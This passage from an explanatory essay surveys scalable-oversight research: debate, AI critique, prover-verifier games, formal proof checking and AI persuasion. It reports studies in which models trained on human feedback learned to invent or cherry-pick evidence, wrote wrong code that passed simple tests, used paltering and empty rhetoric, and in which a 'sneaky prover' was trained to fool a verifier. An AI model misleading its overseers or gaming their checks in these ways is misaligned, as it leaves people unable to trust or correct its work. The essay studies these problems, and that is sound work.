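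The researchers also varied how persuasive the AIs were, using language models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, whereas a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate. That is a good reason to have a second AI argue the other side. But Khan's human judges could understand the story and simply hadn't seen it, so a genuine quotation could often settle the question, whereas a loan officer who reads a clause from a contract may still not know what it means in law.

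*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing people on work beyond their own expertise. Its topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, and neither debater could quote from a text hidden from the judges. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent after they read a debate, but fell from 51 to 49 per cent among those who questioned a single adviser.

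This is encouraging, but less so than the size of the gain suggests. Judging from the published percentages, the debate group had about 92 judges, so the 95 per cent interval around its final score runs from roughly 47 to 68, which includes the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. The group also started ten points lower than the other, so it had more room to improve. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised the score to 65 per cent, but letting judges discuss the debate afterwards did not help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged claims better with a debate than with a single adviser, in its case claims about COVID-19. The single adviser tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

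A full debate may be unnecessary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on code and logic problems and found that one independent critique gave most of the benefit. The critique helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. Some judges instead took it as testimony and checked less. The judges in these experiments were AI systems, but a person could easily respond the same way.

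A loan officer can check a specific criticism, such as that the December figure has no bank statement behind it, but she can only accept or reject a general one, such as that the file is unreliable. AI critics also make mistakes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models sometimes reported faults in correct code and approved incorrect code, and that more elaborate instructions could make them report more faults that weren't there.

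Another approach, tested in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), is to have two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest AI judges' results by 6.3 per cent on average but slightly worsened the results of the stronger judges, who seemed to learn from the conflict. People might also do better with this approach if they are like the weaker judges, but two AIs that make the same mistake would have no disagreement to work through.

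None of these oversight methods is in routine use yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

### Training models to be checkable

Developers can change how the AI writes instead of helping the judge. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with people rating a model's answers. A second model learns to imitate those ratings, and the first is then trained to give answers that the second rates highly. This works badly if the human raters can't tell which answers are right.

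In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could judge a model's work before and after it was trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Thirty-five people judged its answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged its computer programs, with ten minutes for each. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 41 per cent of wrong answers before the training and 65 per cent afterwards, although the model had barely become more accurate. Their overall error rate rose from 43 to 59 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

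The model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. On the programming task, it wrote less readable code that was wrong but passed the simple tests people tended to run. Nobody had told it to mislead anyone. The percentages don't carry over to current products, because the models were small and are now old, and the judges worked under time pressure, as overseers at work also do.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for a better training goal than approval. They first trained a model on school mathematics only for correct answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people who had 45 seconds to check each one judged them less accurately.

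Their remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. As the helpful prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. As the sneaky prover, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

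In each round, the sneaky prover finds wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and the next round's verifier is trained on them. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting every solution from the helpful prover (completeness) and rejecting every wrong solution from a sneaky one (soundness), though in practice it does neither perfectly.

The small verifier was a partly successful substitute for a human. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. They became worse at catching the sneaky prover's mistakes, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws. Training the helpful prover to be readable also left it less accurate than the model trained only to be correct, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

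*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between two models to make solutions easier to check without making the system less accurate. One model solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution. The researchers still have to test the rewritten solutions on people.

Both methods start from problems with known answers, and almost any adult could check school mathematics given more time. It is unclear whether the training would help someone who couldn't check the work even with a week to do it. The size of the gap in ability seems to matter too. Kirchner's training became unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover, perhaps because such a weak verifier can't check the work however clearly the prover writes it.

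### Proofs that no person has digested

An overseer would be much safer if her decision didn't depend on being convinced. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person accepts an AI's claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on its chance of letting a false claim through. If each check has at most a one in two chance of passing a false claim, whatever happened in earlier checks, a false claim will pass ten checks less than once in a thousand attempts, however eloquent the AI is.

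Machine-checked mathematics goes furthest in letting people check work beyond their own expertise. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI writes both a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small program then confirms that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, so nobody has to understand the proof or even read it.

Checking a proof by computer can be more reliable than human review. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents did the work in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

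A proof checker can't tell whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. If a theorem assumes something impossible, the checker will certify it, since a claim that covers no cases has no exceptions. Definitions can also mislead. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for the natural numbers, so a familiar-looking formula may mean something unexpected.

In 2026, OpenAI produced a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, as Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) describes. Two months later, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof, which also has a computer-checkable version, that this can happen with no outside force, as Terence Tao reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). A checker can certify both proofs, but somebody has to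 read the statements and know what the force does to see that the claims differ and why mathematicians wanted the one without the force.

With a proof checker, people only have to read the statement being proved, which takes far less work than reading the proof. But understanding the statement still requires expertise. Someone who has never studied fluid flow could confirm that the checker reported success without knowing what it had proved.

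Little of a loan officer's work can be formally proved, because whether a roofer will repay a loan can't be deduced from axioms. Software could prove that the roofer's twelve monthly income figures add up to the yearly total, but the loan officer would have to confirm that "income" meant his profit and not his takings. Similarly, the Python code that ignored refunds passed its automatic checks because none of them covered refunds.

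### Informing or convincing

Where no such check exists, people have to rely partly on whether an argument convinces them, and AI has become very good at convincing people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Getting someone to donate isn't the same as getting her to approve a wrong answer, but an overseer who trusts an argument because it convinces her has less protection than she may think.

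Training can unintentionally make this worse. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after training on human feedback. The share of its answers that got the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80 per cent, which a company tracking only satisfaction would have counted as progress. But in a simulated marketplace, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead).

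An explanation may persuade people because it tells them something true and relevant. Researchers can test this by measuring whether it widens the gap between p, the share of right answers that people accept, and q, the share of wrong answers that they accept.

A bank can run that test on its officers before it buys a system, but a carer who asks a chatbot about a dose of medicine can't. She may find a wrong answer just as convincing as a right one. She could ask the chatbot to argue for a different dose, since reading both sides helped people on the questions that Recchia's model got wrong. But she might find both arguments convincing, and she would still need to ask a pharmacist.
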